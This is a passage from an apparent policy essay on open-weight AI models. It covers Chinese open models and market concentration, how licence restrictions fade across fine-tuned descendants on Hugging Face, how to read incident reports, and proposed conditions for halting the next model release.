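Among these six models, the Herfindahl index by company is 0.17, equivalent to 5.7 companies with equal shares, close to the maximum of six. By country it is 0.81, equivalent to 1.2 countries with equal shares, because five of the developers are Chinese. The calculation leaves out every smaller model and everything outside OpenRouter, but it shows how the same figures can support opposite conclusions. An American software company has more suppliers to choose from than before, while a government worried about depending on one foreign country has fewer options than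 it did.

Three of the newcomers, Tencent, Xiaomi and Alibaba, are among China's largest technology companies and have their own customers and products. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes that Singapore's national AI programme now builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek across Africa. This fits the argument about distribution, although different firms control that distribution.

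Singapore is still less dependent than an API customer would be. The US directive of June 2026 cut off every user of Claude Fable 5, but Beijing could not stop Singapore from using a Qwen model it had already downloaded. Beijing could press Alibaba to keep the next version private, and Singapore's copy would then slowly fall behind newer models.

Chinese open models have spread the power to use AI, including to people who do not trust China. They have also added several companies, most of them under one government, to the few that can build near the frontier. But they have given the public little say, since a user in Nairobi has no more influence over DeepSeek's decisions than over OpenAI's.

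### Altered copies and lost licences

Hosting sites provide the best public view of what happens to a model after release. Reviewers can count the altered copies, see which model each came from, and test the most popular ones for missing safeguards and new abilities. They cannot see copies that people keep on their own machines or share privately, which are the ones a careful criminal would use.

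Developers often publish a model on the condition that nobody uses it for surveillance, weapons or other listed purposes. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined how long such conditions remain visible. They collected records of 2.14 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between models and the models they were fine-tuned, compressed or merged from. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with restrictions.

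Public evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps away from the original model. On the fitted curve, about 59% of models still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. A copy inherits the model's abilities automatically, but someone has to restate the restrictions each time.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records which conditions applied. This was possible for 38% of models one step away. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 9% at seven steps.

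Licences hold up better in ordinary software. On PyPI, the main library of Python packages, they also became less restrictive at first, but this trend levelled off after two steps. Software packages list the other packages they need in a form that a program can read, so the connection between them remains visible.

Many models have no clear restriction to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to an acceptable use policy. More than 60% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant such broad rights that a separate policy may have no legal force. The latest Swiss public model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), combines an Apache licence with a download page that records each person's agreement to a use policy. This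 gives the developers better evidence of consent than a link to the policy would, but someone who gets a copy elsewhere never sees the page.

Applications rarely keep the licence conditions of the models they include. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software projects kept the restrictions of the AI-specific licences on their models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts the figure at 4.2%. The figures differ tenfold, but with either one, a model's developer cannot expect its licence conditions to reach the people who use the finished product.

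Hosting sites could make licence conditions easier to trace. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a rule that copies inherit their parent's licence had no effect until a site enforced it in more than half of cases, because many families of models have no clear licence to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, outsiders could trace conditions across about 20 steps on average, up from seven, though the result varied widely between simulations.

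Provenance marks would depend less on uploaders. A developer could hide a signature in the weights, or a site could keep a register of which model came from which. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explores a way to recover missing records by comparing models, and to spot copies that have dropped their parent's conditions. Xu and colleagues consider the technology immature. Even a mark that survived fine-tuning would identify a model only after investigators had obtained it.

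The loss of licence conditions mainly affects people who want to obey them, such as a bank that cannot follow a restriction it has never seen. Criminals would ignore the restriction anyway. The figures are therefore good evidence that licences are a weak safeguard, but they are poor evidence of how much harm open models have done.

### Reading incident reports

Incident reports come closer to measuring harm. A useful report would include the model and version, whether the attacker used a downloaded copy or an API, any changes made to the model, and what the model contributed that a search engine or an older model would not have. Without that last detail, reviewers would blame AI for crimes that would have happened anyway.

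A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because people who run a downloaded model at home leave no logs for investigators to search. If each serious misuse had a one in five chance of being traced to the model behind it, there would be about a one in three chance that five misuses all went untraced. Reports can also increase because investigators have improved or more people are using AI, so reviewers should take both into account.

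### Signs that should stop the next release

Developers and regulators cannot undo a release, but they can let its results decide what happens to the next one. They should agree on the stopping conditions while the weights are still private. These would be reasonable:

1. An outside team restores a blocked ability for much less money or effort than the developer predicted.
2. Investigators confirm that a published model gave an attacker serious help that existing tools would not have given.
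3. Testers find that an altered copy, or the model combined with new software, exceeds the danger limit set before release.
4. Defenders have not yet repaired most of the serious flaws that the previous model could find.
5. The combined risk from all releases reaches the agreed ceiling.
6. Hosting sites or developers stop supplying the information needed to check the other five.

One confirmed case should be enough to meet the second condition, since several others may have gone unnoticed. The sixth prevents a developer from benefiting when nobody can see what is happening. Lost licence conditions are not on the list because they are so common that they would stop almost every release, but they are a reason never to count a licence as a safeguard.

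Each condition should stop only the releases it is relevant to. Özcan and colleagues want stricter requirements for more capable models, and the same principle applies here. A failed safeguard against biological misuse is a reason to hold back other models that rely on it, but not a small translation model that never had the dangerous ability. A hold should end when the developer has fixed the problem and outsiders have tested the repair. A few months without reported misuse would not be enough, because so much misuse goes unrecorded.

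Suppose Heron's developer publishes the small model it distilled from Heron after spending $200,000 trying and failing to restore the hacking ability. Four months later, a group of students restores it for $3,000. All the company can do about the copies already in circulation is warn software maintainers and help them with repairs. It had also planned to publish a larger model protected in the same way, but the first condition now requires it to keep those weights private. It can keep selling access to Heron through an API, where it can still change the safeguards. If a rival then publishes a model as capable as the larger one, the company can ask the regulator to compare the two. The regulator should lift the hold only if the company's model would add little to what attackers could already do with the rival's.
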